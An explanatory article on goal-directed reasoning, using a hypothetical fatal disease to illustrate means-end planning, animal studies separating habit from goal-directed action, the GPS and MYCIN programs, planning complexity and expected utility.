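# Goal-Directed Reasoning: How an Agent with a Fixed Goal Chooses Its Means, with Curing a Disease as the Example

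## What is goal-directed reasoning?

Goal-directed reasoning is thinking that starts from a desired outcome and chooses actions based on a prediction that they will bring it about. Philosophers have long discussed it as means-end reasoning, psychologists test for it in people and animals, and computer scientists write programs that do it. Someone who takes an umbrella because the sky is dark is reasoning this way, but someone who takes one every morning regardless of the weather probably isn't.

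Aristotle gave an early example from medicine in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He pointed out that a physician takes healing as the goal and deliberates only about the means. If several means would work, the physician asks which is easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to get it, then how to get whatever that requires, until he reaches something he can do himself or have a friend do. If a step is impossible, for example because it needs money he cannot get, he gives up the plan. Aristotle compared this to how a geometer analyzes a finished figure to learn how to draw it, where the last step of the analysis is the first step of the drawing.

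He also held that people deliberate only about things they can affect and whose outcome is uncertain, and medicine was one of his examples. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, because no action can alter them. People who can write don't deliberate about how to form a letter, because they have no doubt about how to do it.

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* describes how a physician reasons from the goal of health back to something he can do. For the patient to be healthy, his body must be in a uniform state. This requires heat, which the physician can produce at once by rubbing. Aristotle called the reasoning from health to rubbing "thinking" and the process from rubbing back to health "making". Computer scientists now call the thinking part backward chaining. The physiology is obsolete, but the method does not depend on it. Aristotle adds that warmth may be a part of health, or may only lead,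 perhaps through several more steps, to a part of it. An agent needs to know which is true to decide what an intermediate result is worth.

### Disease D and the basic terms

Disease D is an invented fatal disease that 100,000 people have. An agent's goal is for as many of them as possible to be alive and free of it in ten years. The agent can be anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a research institute or a machine.

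The agent's *final goal*, the outcome it wants for its own sake, is for patients to be alive and free of D. This goal can be partly achieved. A plan that saves 40,000 people is better than one that saves 30,000, so if a cure for everybody proves impossible, the agent pursues the best remaining plan.

A *subgoal*, or instrumental goal, is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve another goal. Finding a compound that halts D in mice would be one. We can test this by supposing that success in mice had no bearing on success in patients. The agent would no longer want to find such a compound, but it would still want to cure the patients.

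To relate results in mice to patients, the agent needs a *world model*, which is whatever it uses to predict the effects of its actions. That could be a computer simulation, physiology textbooks, or a clinician's sense of how people with D decline. If the world model is wrong, the agent can choose bad actions even when the rest of its reasoning is faultless.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses for its predicted outcome. For example, the agent might plan to test 500 compounds in cells, then the best five in mice, then the best of those in patients. Nobody could follow such a sequence exactly over ten years, because each step depends on the results of the last. A *policy* instead specifies an action for each situation that may arise. If the best compound damages the liver, the agent moves to the next one; if all five fail, it returns to testing in cells with a different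 kind of molecule.

A *constraint* limits what the agent may do, regardless of the results. "Give no patient an experimental drug without consent" is a constraint if it holds even when breaking it would save a thousand more people. If the agent instead counted a breach as bad and weighed it against the lives saved, the rule would not be a constraint, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the breach.

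### How the agent arrives at a plan

The agent reasons in a loop. It proposes a plan, predicts the outcome with its world model, and evaluates that outcome against the goal. It then revises the plan or proposes another, and repeats the process until it has a plan good enough to act on or runs out of time to think.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agent's predictions are certain and that a drug already exists which slows D without removing it. The agent first considers giving this drug to everyone. It predicts that 50,000 patients will be alive in year ten, all still with D. Only patients free of the disease count toward the goal, so the plan scores zero. The agent then considers spending everything on developing a cure. It predicts that the cure will arrive in year eight, when only 10,000 patients are left to take it, so this plan scores 10,000. The prediction also shows that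 the score is low because most patients die waiting. The agent therefore revises the plan to include giving patients the slowing drug while it develops the cure. Paying for the drug delays the cure to year nine, but 55,000 people are still alive to receive it.

The slowing drug contributes nothing to the goal by itself but adds 45,000 lives in combination, so the agent has to evaluate the predicted outcome of a whole plan instead of adding up scores for its steps. The example also shows that subgoals come from planning. The agent arrived at the aim of keeping people alive until year nine by working on the plan, without anyone giving it that aim.

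Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, call the parts of such a loop the actor (which proposes), the model (which predicts) and the critic (which evaluates). A poor actor makes the agent slow, or leaves it with a mediocre plan because it never proposes the good one. A poor model yields plans that look excellent but fail. With a poor critic, the plans may work perfectly but achieve the wrong thing. For example, a critic that counted survivors without checking whether they still had D would have rated the slowing drug alone, with 50,000 survivors, far above the plan that cured 10,000.

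In practice, people rarely lay out a whole plan before they start predicting, and they rely heavily on experience to decide what to propose. A chemist, for example, starts with molecules that resemble past successes rather than considering every possible one. Sometimes no search is necessary. If the level of a drug in the blood is proportional to the dose, a doctor who wants a certain level can calculate the dose by division.

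Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call an agent that reasons this way *consequentialist*. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, a reference work written largely by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines this as reasoning that "selects policies on the basis of their predicted consequences". The agent does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers.

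Under this definition, anyone who expects the D agent to pay for a clinical trial because it wants patients cured assumes that the agent can forecast what would happen with and without the trial, that the two forecasts differ in the number of patients cured, that the agent ranks outcomes by that number, and that it does whatever leads to the higher-ranked outcome. If any of these assumptions were false, the agent might want patients cured and still not pay. Because forecasts are usually uncertain, ranking outcomes isn't enough. The agent also needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, so that it can compare actions by their expected utility.

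Consequentialism in this cognitive sense is different from the moral theory of the same name, which holds that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. A surgeon who believes lying is wrong regardless of its consequences rejects the moral theory, but she still decides where to cut by predicting what each cut would do. A competent poisoner is equally a consequentialist in the cognitive sense, because he also chooses his means by predicting their effects.

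Goal-directed reasoning can be limited to a single domain. A chess program that searches ahead is consequentialist only about the board. People's chains of prediction cross from one domain into another, which Arbital's entry treats as critical to human intelligence. For example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car to go and fetch milk. Curing D would take similar chains, because a molecule can't help patients until it has passed toxicology tests and a clinical trial, been approved by a regulator, and been manufactured.

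### Habit, and how to tell it from a goal

Plenty of useful behaviour involves no forecast of its results. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) gives the common neuroscience definition of a habit as an automatic behaviour that a stimulus triggers without any representation of a current goal. The idea owes much to Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a lever. As Blaisdell recounts in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (2008), the cats at first clawed and bit at everything, but the useless movements gradually disappeared over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that a good result strengthens the bond between a situation and a response, and that the cat learns nothing about the result itself. On this view, an animal presses a lever because pressing produced food before, without any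 thought of the food now.

Such a habit looks the same from the outside as a plan to get food. The two lead to different behavior if the food loses its value while the animal is away from the lever. When it returns, an animal that presses to get the food should press less, while one that presses from habit should carry on, since nothing has weakened the bond.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test on hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. (Blaisdell describes the method as pairing the food with a mild toxin that upsets the stomach, well away from the lever.) The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no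 longer produced food. Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food. The result was the same in an experiment where the two foods had come on separate days and in another where they had alternated within each session.

The control group rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation, because both groups had acquired an aversion to a food, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were of similar strength. The lever delivered no food during the test, so no rat could discover that pressing now brought something nasty. A rat that held back must therefore have combined two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. That is means-end reasoning on a very small scale, or at least something that has the same effect. The rats did not stop pressing altogether, though, and some of the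 remaining presses may well have been habit.

Colwill and Rescorla got a more specific result in 1985, in an experiment that Blaisdell also describes. Their rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After the experimenters made one food unappealing, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it but not on the other, so they seem to have expected a particular outcome from each action.

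Researchers are less sure how the food loses its value. In several experiments, a rat that had been ill kept pressing unless it had tasted the food again in the meantime. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, take this to mean that the rat has to taste the food and find it unpleasant, rather than simply infer that it now leads to illness. Rescorla, however, found that the food lost its value without a second tasting. Balleine and colleagues think the distance between the action and the food explains the discrepancy, and they tested this by training rats on a two-step task. After one bout of illness, the rats immediately performed the step nearest the sugar solution less, but they reduced the earlier step only after tasting the solution again.

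Training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) taught 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Some mice spent two days on the final training schedule, and the rest, the overtrained group, spent seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink freely, either the flavour it had worked for or a different one. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much either way. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, the overtrained mice became sensitive to the drink's value again, which suggests that they had known all along what the lever was for.

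Repetition is not the only factor in forming a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that were still goal-directed after 66 sessions in which the signal to press led to food only about half the time. When food was available at every signal, a habit formed. Bouton's explanation is that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the result is certain, which resembles Aristotle's remark about forming letters.

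The test is harder to interpret in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students for one or three days with money as the reward, then changed one outcome from a gain to a loss. Extra training made no difference, and most of the students behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who kept responding for the bad outcome tended to be students for whom the devaluation had not properly worked, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. Earlier studies had used snacks, and a participant who keeps earning a snack after eating too much of it may just want it for later. If the devaluation fails to remove the goal, an observer can therefore mistake goal-directed behaviour for a habit.

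Nobody has ever cured disease D, so no action can have become a habit by curing it. Habits can still guide many steps within a plan, from handling a pipette to guessing which molecule to try first.

### Behaving as if planning

Some systems produce results that look planned without forecasting anything. Arbital calls them *pseudoconsequentialist*, and its main example is natural selection. Spiders weave webs today because earlier spiders whose genes built better webs left more offspring, which inherited those genes. No mind had to foresee that the webs would catch prey. Saying that spiders weave webs because webs will catch prey is still a fair approximation, but it relies on what past webs did, so it holds only as long as the future resembles the past.

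While the environment stays the same, an observer cannot distinguish this from planning by its results, but a change can reveal the difference. When humans began to use birth control, sex no longer led reliably to children, yet humans still had the genes that selection had favoured in the old conditions. A planner whose goal was offspring would have seen the problem as soon as it learned what contraception does. The lever experiments also use a change to reveal the difference, but the experimenter changes the value of the outcome rather than what the action leads to.

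Whether a rat that has learned a maze is planning or repeating itself depends on how it was trained, and it takes a test to find out. Arbital's entry also puts such a rat on the as-if side, on the ground that it repeats turns that led to food last time, but that seems too quick. In a 1930 study by Tolman and Honzik, which Blaisdell retells, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food. They found some on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth they made far fewer wrong turns, about as few as rats that had found food there all along. Food could not have strengthened their correct turns during the first ten days, because there was none. Blaisdell cautions that the new food might itself have acted as a reinforcer, which is one reason later experiments spoiled a familiar food instead.

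As-if planning can lead to powerful and complex results. Natural selection produced the spider and its web without forecasting anything, and it eventually produced human beings, who do make forecasts.

### What a fixed goal assumes

The D agent has a fixed goal, which means that it may revise its means and its beliefs, but not what it is trying to achieve. If a trial in year three shows that the slowing drug does nothing, the agent changes its belief about the drug and drops the plan that relied on it, along with the subgoal of getting the drug to every patient. It still scores plans by the number of patients alive and free of D in year ten.

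Aristotle's physician has a fixed goal in a weaker sense than the D agent does. He does not question healing while he acts as a physician, but at other times he may wonder whether to give up medicine. Healing is then one option among several, and he judges them by some further end, which the D agent does not have.

The rats did not have fixed goals either. If Balleine and colleagues are right, tasting the food again changed how much the rat wanted it, not what the rat believed about the lever. Evidence that success in mice does not carry over to patients would lead the D agent to stop the mouse work, much as the rats pressed the lever less, but no evidence would make it stop wanting to cure patients. This is an idealisation, and people fit it badly, since researchers get tired, change fields, or come to care more about the prize than about the disease. It is useful because, when the goal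 stays the same, any change in what the agent does must come from a change in its beliefs or its circumstances.

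## How does an agent work back from a cure to its first step?

Proposing actions at random would almost never produce a plan that cures a disease, so an agent needs a way to find steps worth considering. Aristotle's physician found his by asking what health required. In the late 1950s, the American researchers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that worked in a similar way. In their 1959 report they solve quite a few logic problems, as Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver* notes, but they intended the method for many kinds of problems.

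### Means-ends analysis

GPS uses means-ends analysis, in which it compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces the difference. Often the action isn't possible yet because something it requires (a *precondition*) does not hold. GPS then makes the precondition a new subgoal and applies the same method to it.

*General Problem Solver*, an overview of the program of that name (GPS), lists three basic tasks: transforming one object into another, reducing a difference, and applying an operator, which is an action available to the program. To transform the present state into the goal, GPS has to reduce a difference between them by applying an operator. It uses a table to look up which operators reduce which differences. If the present state does not allow the operator, GPS first has to transform it into one that does, so the cycle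 starts again with that new state as the goal.

Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which driving would reduce, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop that he needs one, so he telephones. Following these preconditions leads him to the telephone, which he would not have thought of by listing things that bring a child closer to a school.

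The patients have disease D, and the goal is for them to be free of it. The agent's table has no entry for this difference because nobody knows of an action that removes D. Means-ends analysis can be applied to almost anything, but someone has to supply the knowledge it relies on, and here the most important piece is missing. Finding an action that removes D therefore becomes a subgoal.

The method can also reject good plans. GPS checks after each subgoal whether it is closer to the goal, according to NMOER Pressbooks' *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*. But some problems can only be solved by temporarily moving further away, as when someone has to row the boat back in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. Paying for the slowing drug delayed the D agent's cure from year eight to year nine. An agent that only accepted steps bringing the cure closer would have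 refused to pay, and 45,000 more people would have died.

### Backward chaining in MYCIN

Backward chaining starts from the goal alone, without comparing it to the present state. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains it with two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A program that chains forward starts from the fact A, concludes B, and then concludes C. A program that chains backward starts from the question of whether C is true. It finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B, then the rule that concludes B, which requires A, so it checks A. Both programs reach the same conclusion, but with hundreds of rules the forward program may derive many conclusions unrelated to C, while the backward program examines only rules relevant to C.

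In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. According to one rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is gram-negative (a category based on how it reacts to a laboratory stain), there is strong evidence that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Each rule has a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of its conclusion, which is 0.8 for this rule.

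Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces how the program gets from the goal of recommending a therapy to a question for the doctor. A consultation consists of an attempt to apply a single rule, the goal rule, and everything else follows from its conditions:

1. The goal rule recommends a therapy if there is an organism that requires one. MYCIN must therefore find out whether there is.
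2. Another rule concludes that an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. MYCIN asks which organisms the laboratory has grown, and must then find out whether each is significant.
3. Five rules help to decide significance. One of them concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. MYCIN must therefore find out where the sample came from.
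4. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

If the doctor answers "blood", MYCIN draws its conclusions in the opposite order. Because blood is normally sterile, the organism is probably significant and therefore requires therapy, so MYCIN can start to compile a list of drugs. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints excerpts from such a consultation about a 55-year-old man. After dozens of questions, the program listed four bacteria that might be responsible and recommended gentamicin, which covers all four.

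Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, carry out the backward reasoning. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions one at a time. When it lacks a fact, it calls FINDOUT, which either derives the fact from other rules, by calling MONITOR again, or asks the doctor. FINDOUT asks the doctor first for laboratory results, using the rules only if the doctor doesn't know, but it tries the rules first for matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is just a contaminant. University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarises the method, leaving out the strengths of conclusions. To prove something, the program first checks whether it is already known. If not, the program finds a rule that concludes it and proves each of the rule's conditions. If there is no such rule, it asks the user.

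A doctor could see the chain by typing WHY in reply to a question. In van Melle's example, MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The doctor types WHY and learns that the answer will help to show whether the organism is a contaminant. A second WHY shows that this matters for deciding whether the organism is causing significant disease. A third shows that this in turn matters for deciding which organisms to treat, so the fact about penicillinase is useful only as a step toward these decisions.

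The chain also lets the program skip questions. If the first condition of a rule is false, MYCIN drops the rule without checking the other conditions. Shortliffe recommends starting new rules with the conditions that appear in the most rules, since one answer can then eliminate many rules.

MYCIN's rules connect evidence with conclusions. Taking a sample from the blood, for example, can provide evidence that a bacterium needs treatment, but it doesn't cause that need. A plan to cure D needs rules that connect actions with effects, such as a rule that giving a patient the right drug causes a cure. The search works the same way with both kinds of rule.

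### How good was MYCIN's advice?

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. An earlier evaluation on blood infections was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program, so this one was blinded. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received were included as a tenth set of prescriptions.

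Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A rating counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought the prescription equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative. With eight evaluators and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
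|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The evaluators often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why the top score, MYCIN's, was only 65%. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

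MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that the program was about as good as specialists than that it was better. The ratings also measure agreement with experts rather than how patients would have fared. A more objective test was whether each treatment would have worked against the pathogen that turned out to be responsible. MYCIN passed in every case, but so did four other prescribers. The hospital's own doctors were one of the four, partly because they gave more drugs than necessary. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

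The score also doesn't show how much backward chaining contributed. Yu and colleagues credit the program's detailed and up-to-date knowledge, the clinical experience behind its rules, and its never leaving out a rare disease. A program that chained forward through the same rules might have done as well, but it would have had no good way to choose its questions.

### Specialists often reason forward

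People who know a field well often don't search backward. In 1986, Vimla Patel and Guy Groen gave seven heart specialists a written case and asked them to explain it. *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization In Diagnostic Explanation* (Patel, Arocha and Groen, 1987) reprints the case. A 27-year-old unemployed man has had a fever and shaking chills for four days, and the day before he came to hospital he lost the sight of one eye for about 45 seconds. He has puncture wounds on his left arm and a heart murmur. The correct diagnosis is acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves.

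Patel and Groen counted a step as forward if it went from a finding to a hypothesis, and backward if it went from a hypothesis to a finding. An expert might reason forward from the puncture wounds to drug injection and then to a bacterial infection, and separately from the murmur to a leaking aortic valve. *From Children's Arithmetic To Medical Problem Solving* (Groen and Jerney, 1987) reports that pure forward reasoning could account for the explanations of the specialists who got the diagnosis right. Those who got it wrong tended to mix the two directions, starting from a broad hypothesis and working down to the details of the case or to irrelevant rules.

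A specialist who already knows what a murmur of this kind means can reason straight from it to the leaking valve. Telling a student to reason forward wouldn't supply that knowledge, so we shouldn't conclude that reasoning forward makes a doctor accurate. The evidence is also indirect. The specialists were explaining a case they had already read, and someone who has worked out the answer may present it as a tidy argument from the facts, however they found it. Groen and Jerney themselves treat the link between such explanations and how doctors reach a diagnosis as a hypothesis.

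A follow-up by Patel and colleagues suggests that the direction of reasoning depends on how familiar the problem is. They gave the same case to six cardiologists, six surgeons and six psychiatrists. All six cardiologists explained the valve problem, but only two mentioned drug injection, compared with five psychiatrists and all six surgeons. One psychiatrist attributed everything to the effects of the drug and ignored the heart. The doctors tended to reason forward about the parts they knew well, and either ignored the unfamiliar parts or worked backward to them from a hypothesis. Some switched repeatedly between the two directions. One cardiologist mixed them even when explaining the main diagnosis, so the division in the 1986 study was probably less clear than it first seemed.

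Groen and Patel later proposed that people chain forward until they notice that their understanding of the case is incomplete or wrong, then chain backward. Groen and Jerney based a program on this proposal. It reaches the diagnosis of endocarditis by chaining forward, which shows that forward rules are enough for this case. The program had no backward chaining yet, so it could not test that part of the proposal. A later review, *Diagnostic reasoning in cardiovascular medicine*, likewise finds that experts and novices use the same process, and that experts do better because they can draw on relevant experience.

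If this is right, an agent searches backward when its knowledge doesn't lead directly from its current situation to its goal. A doctor treating a familiar infection can go from the findings to the drug with little search. The D agent has no experience of curing D, so it has to work backward from the cure.

### From cured patients to an experiment that can start today

Suppose that D kills people because of a harmful protein that their cells produce, but that nobody knows which protein it is. The agent asks what the goal requires, then what that requires, and so on:

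1. For patients to be alive and free of D in year ten, they must take a drug that removes it before it kills them.
2. For them to take the drug, a regulator must approve it and a factory must make enough of it.
3. For the regulator to approve it, a large trial must show that it removes D without doing too much harm.
4. For the large trial to go ahead, small trials must find a dose that volunteers can tolerate.
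5. For the small trials to go ahead, a compound must halt D in mice and pass toxicology tests in animals.
6. For a compound to be worth testing in animals, it must stop the disease process in patients' cells in a dish.
7. For chemists to find such a compound among thousands, they need a quick test of whether a compound blocks the harmful protein.
8. To build the test, they must know which protein to block. They can look for it by switching off genes one at a time in cells from patients and seeing which cells recover.

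The laboratory already has patients' cells and the tools to edit their genes, so the agent can stop working backward and start the experiment. Laboratories switch off genes for many reasons, so no one could tell from the experiment alone that it was a way to save lives. The agent chooses it because the seven steps above it connect it to the cure.

The chain is one of many possible paths. At step one, the agent could have considered a gene therapy or a transplant instead of a drug. At step seven, chemists could try compounds directly on patients' cells, without knowing what the compounds do. An agent that wants a good plan has to explore some of these alternatives, so it matters how many there are.

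### Why direction matters

Suppose the agent could take any of ten actions at every stage. To search forward through all eight-step plans, it would have to consider 10⁸ sequences, or 100 million, most of which would have nothing to do with D. Now suppose there are three plausible ways to bring about each thing the agent needs. To search backward through eight steps, it would have to consider 3⁸ sequences, or 6,561. At one second per sequence, the forward search would take more than three years and the backward search less than two hours.

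Searching backward is faster here because of the assumption that ten actions are possible at each step but only three are relevant. If the numbers were reversed, searching forward would be faster. Chess programs mostly search forward, because the current position allows a few dozen legal moves, while the number of checkmate positions is enormous. Diagnosis can be similar, since a cardiologist who hears a murmur can consider the few causes it suggests instead of starting from a list of all diseases.

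An agent can also search forward from what it can do now and backward from the cure, and look for a point where the two searches meet. With the numbers above, two steps forward give 100 sequences and six steps back give 729. The total of 829 is about an eighth of what the backward search alone would produce. The agent then has to check whether anything it can bring about in two steps is something the backward chains require. A research institute might do this by asking its laboratories what they could find out this year while its planners work back from the cure.

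All these figures grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Choosing the right direction greatly reduces the number of sequences to consider, but a long plan still leaves many. If the chain had sixteen steps instead of eight, the backward search would have to consider about 43 million sequences.

### Where working backward breaks down

Backward chaining works best when the agent can deal with each subgoal separately, but sometimes achieving one subgoal undoes another. In the Sussman anomaly, an example from the 1970s, block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a program starts with the subgoal of A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with B on C, it buries A under both other blocks. The program can build the tower in three moves by putting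 C on the table, B on C, and then A on B. To find this solution, it has to do part of the work for one subgoal, complete the other, and then return to the first.

The D agent could run into the same problem. It wants every patient on the slowing drug, and it wants a trial that shows whether a new drug works. If the trial measures how fast patients decline, the slowing drug hides the new drug's effect, because hardly anyone still declines quickly. Taking patients off the slowing drug would undo the first subgoal. Measuring the harmful protein in their blood might solve the problem if the agent took a sample from each patient before the slowing drug changed the level. It would only think to take those samples if it planned for the trial and the slowing drug together.

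Even without such conflicts, planning is hard in general. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe more than a billion different situations. A problem that is short to describe can also require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With twenty discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In 1994, the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that just deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, even when yes-or-no facts describe every situation and the agent knows exactly what each action does. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

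The result applies to any planning method, including backward chaining, but it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that planning a cure for D would be that hard. Real planners manage because they know a lot about their problem and accept a plan that is good enough. A drug developer, for example, already knows that toxicology tests come before trials in people.

A more serious problem for D is that some of the causal links are unknown. When MYCIN needs a fact and has no rule for it, it asks the doctor, and if the doctor doesn't know either, it ignores the rule that needed the fact. An agent trying to cure D can't ignore the question of which protein causes the harm, because the rest of its plan depends on the answer. It has to make finding the answer a subgoal and run an experiment.

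The agent may also be wrong about what it needs to learn. In building the chain, it assumed that blocking a single protein would cure D. If the laboratory switches off every gene in turn and no cells recover, then steps seven and eight were wrong, and the agent needs another way to find a compound. Steps one to five would mostly still apply, since nearly any new drug needs approval, trials and animal tests. An agent can therefore plan the later stages in some detail before it knows what the early ones are.

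### Why the plan has to be a policy

Because the agent has to learn as it goes, it can't settle on a single sequence of actions. Suppose it expects to run twenty experiments, each of which can succeed, fail or give an unclear result. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. An agent that took one second to decide what to do in each case would need about 110 years, and patients with D would die long before it finished.

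A policy can cover many of these cases with one rule. For example, the rule to return to cells if all five compounds fail in mice applies however the earlier experiments turned out. If the agent's next decision depended only on how many experiments had succeeded, failed or been unclear, and not on which ones, the 3.5 billion sequences would reduce to 231 situations. In practice, which experiment succeeded usually matters, so the reduction would be smaller, but grouping similar cases still saves a great deal of work.

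The agent can also put off most decisions. It plans the next few experiments carefully and the rest in outline, then plans again when results arrive. Three experiments with three possible results each give only 27 sequences of results, which a research team could discuss in an afternoon. MYCIN did something similar within a single consultation, extending its chain of rules according to the doctor's answers. Curing D would require replanning for ten years, and some AI theorists argue that only a machine that pursues a goal could do this.

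Replanning works badly when an early action removes an option that the agent will need later. If the agent gives every patient the slowing drug in year one and doesn't think about the trial until year five, it can no longer collect blood samples from before the treatment. To avoid this, the agent has to look far enough ahead before doing anything irreversible to see what a later step might require, though it doesn't need a complete plan for year five.

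## How does it choose between plans that may fail?

Working backward from a cure may give the D agent several plans, but it can't be certain what each one would achieve. Suppose it has to choose between two research programmes. Programme P is sure to cure 60,000 of the 100,000 patients. Programme Q has a 50% chance of curing everyone and a 50% chance of curing no one. The goal of curing as many patients as possible doesn't settle the choice, because Q could cure more people than P or fewer.

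An agent that wants to cure as many people as possible prefers P, since Q would cure only 50,000 people on average. An agent that values only ending the disease prefers Q, because P cannot end it. The second goal made sense for smallpox, since countries could stop vaccinating only once nobody had the virus, though it may sound strange for D.

Two agents can agree that every extra cure is an improvement and still choose differently between P and Q. Suppose one agent scores curing no one as 0, curing 60,000 people as 60 and curing everyone as 100, while another scores the same outcomes as 0, 36 and 100. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, and Q scores 50 on average for both. The first agent chooses P because it scores P at 60, and the second chooses Q because it scores P at only 36. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same point about any scale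 that records only the order of outcomes, since changing the numbers without changing the order can reverse which gamble has the higher average.

### Expected utility

The agent therefore needs a *utility* for each outcome, a number that shows how much better it is than the others. The *expected utility* of a plan is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

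EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the plan with the largest sum.

We can find an agent's utilities by offering it simple gambles. For example, we can let it choose between curing 60,000 people for certain and a gamble that cures either everyone or no one, then vary the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of success, curing 60,000 people is worth 60% as much to it as curing everyone, and if the chance is 36%, it is worth 36% as much. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

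The agent can first choose between a few simple gambles, then use the utilities those choices imply to evaluate complicated plans about which it has no direct opinion. The method is therefore not circular, even though the agent has to make some choices before it has utilities to guide them.

There is a good argument for valuing each cure equally. If nobody knows which patients P would cure, each patient has a 60% chance of being cured under P and a 50% chance under Q, so every patient who wants the best chance of a cure would choose P.

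### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that maximising expected utility follows from four conditions on an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states them formally. In plain words, they are:

- **Completeness:** Given any two plans, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
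- **Transitivity:** If it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then it likes P at least as much as R.
- **Continuity:** If it ranks one outcome between two others, there is some gamble on the best and the worst that it likes exactly as much as the middle one.
- **Independence:** If it prefers P to Q, adding the same chance of the same other outcome to both doesn't change its preference. For example, it should still prefer P if there is a 30% chance that a rival laboratory will cure everyone whichever programme it chooses.

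According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the plan with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This is true even if the agent never calculates anything. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent should value, since an agent that prefers P and one that prefers Q can both meet all four conditions. Whoever gives the D agent its goal therefore has to decide how much each outcome is worth.

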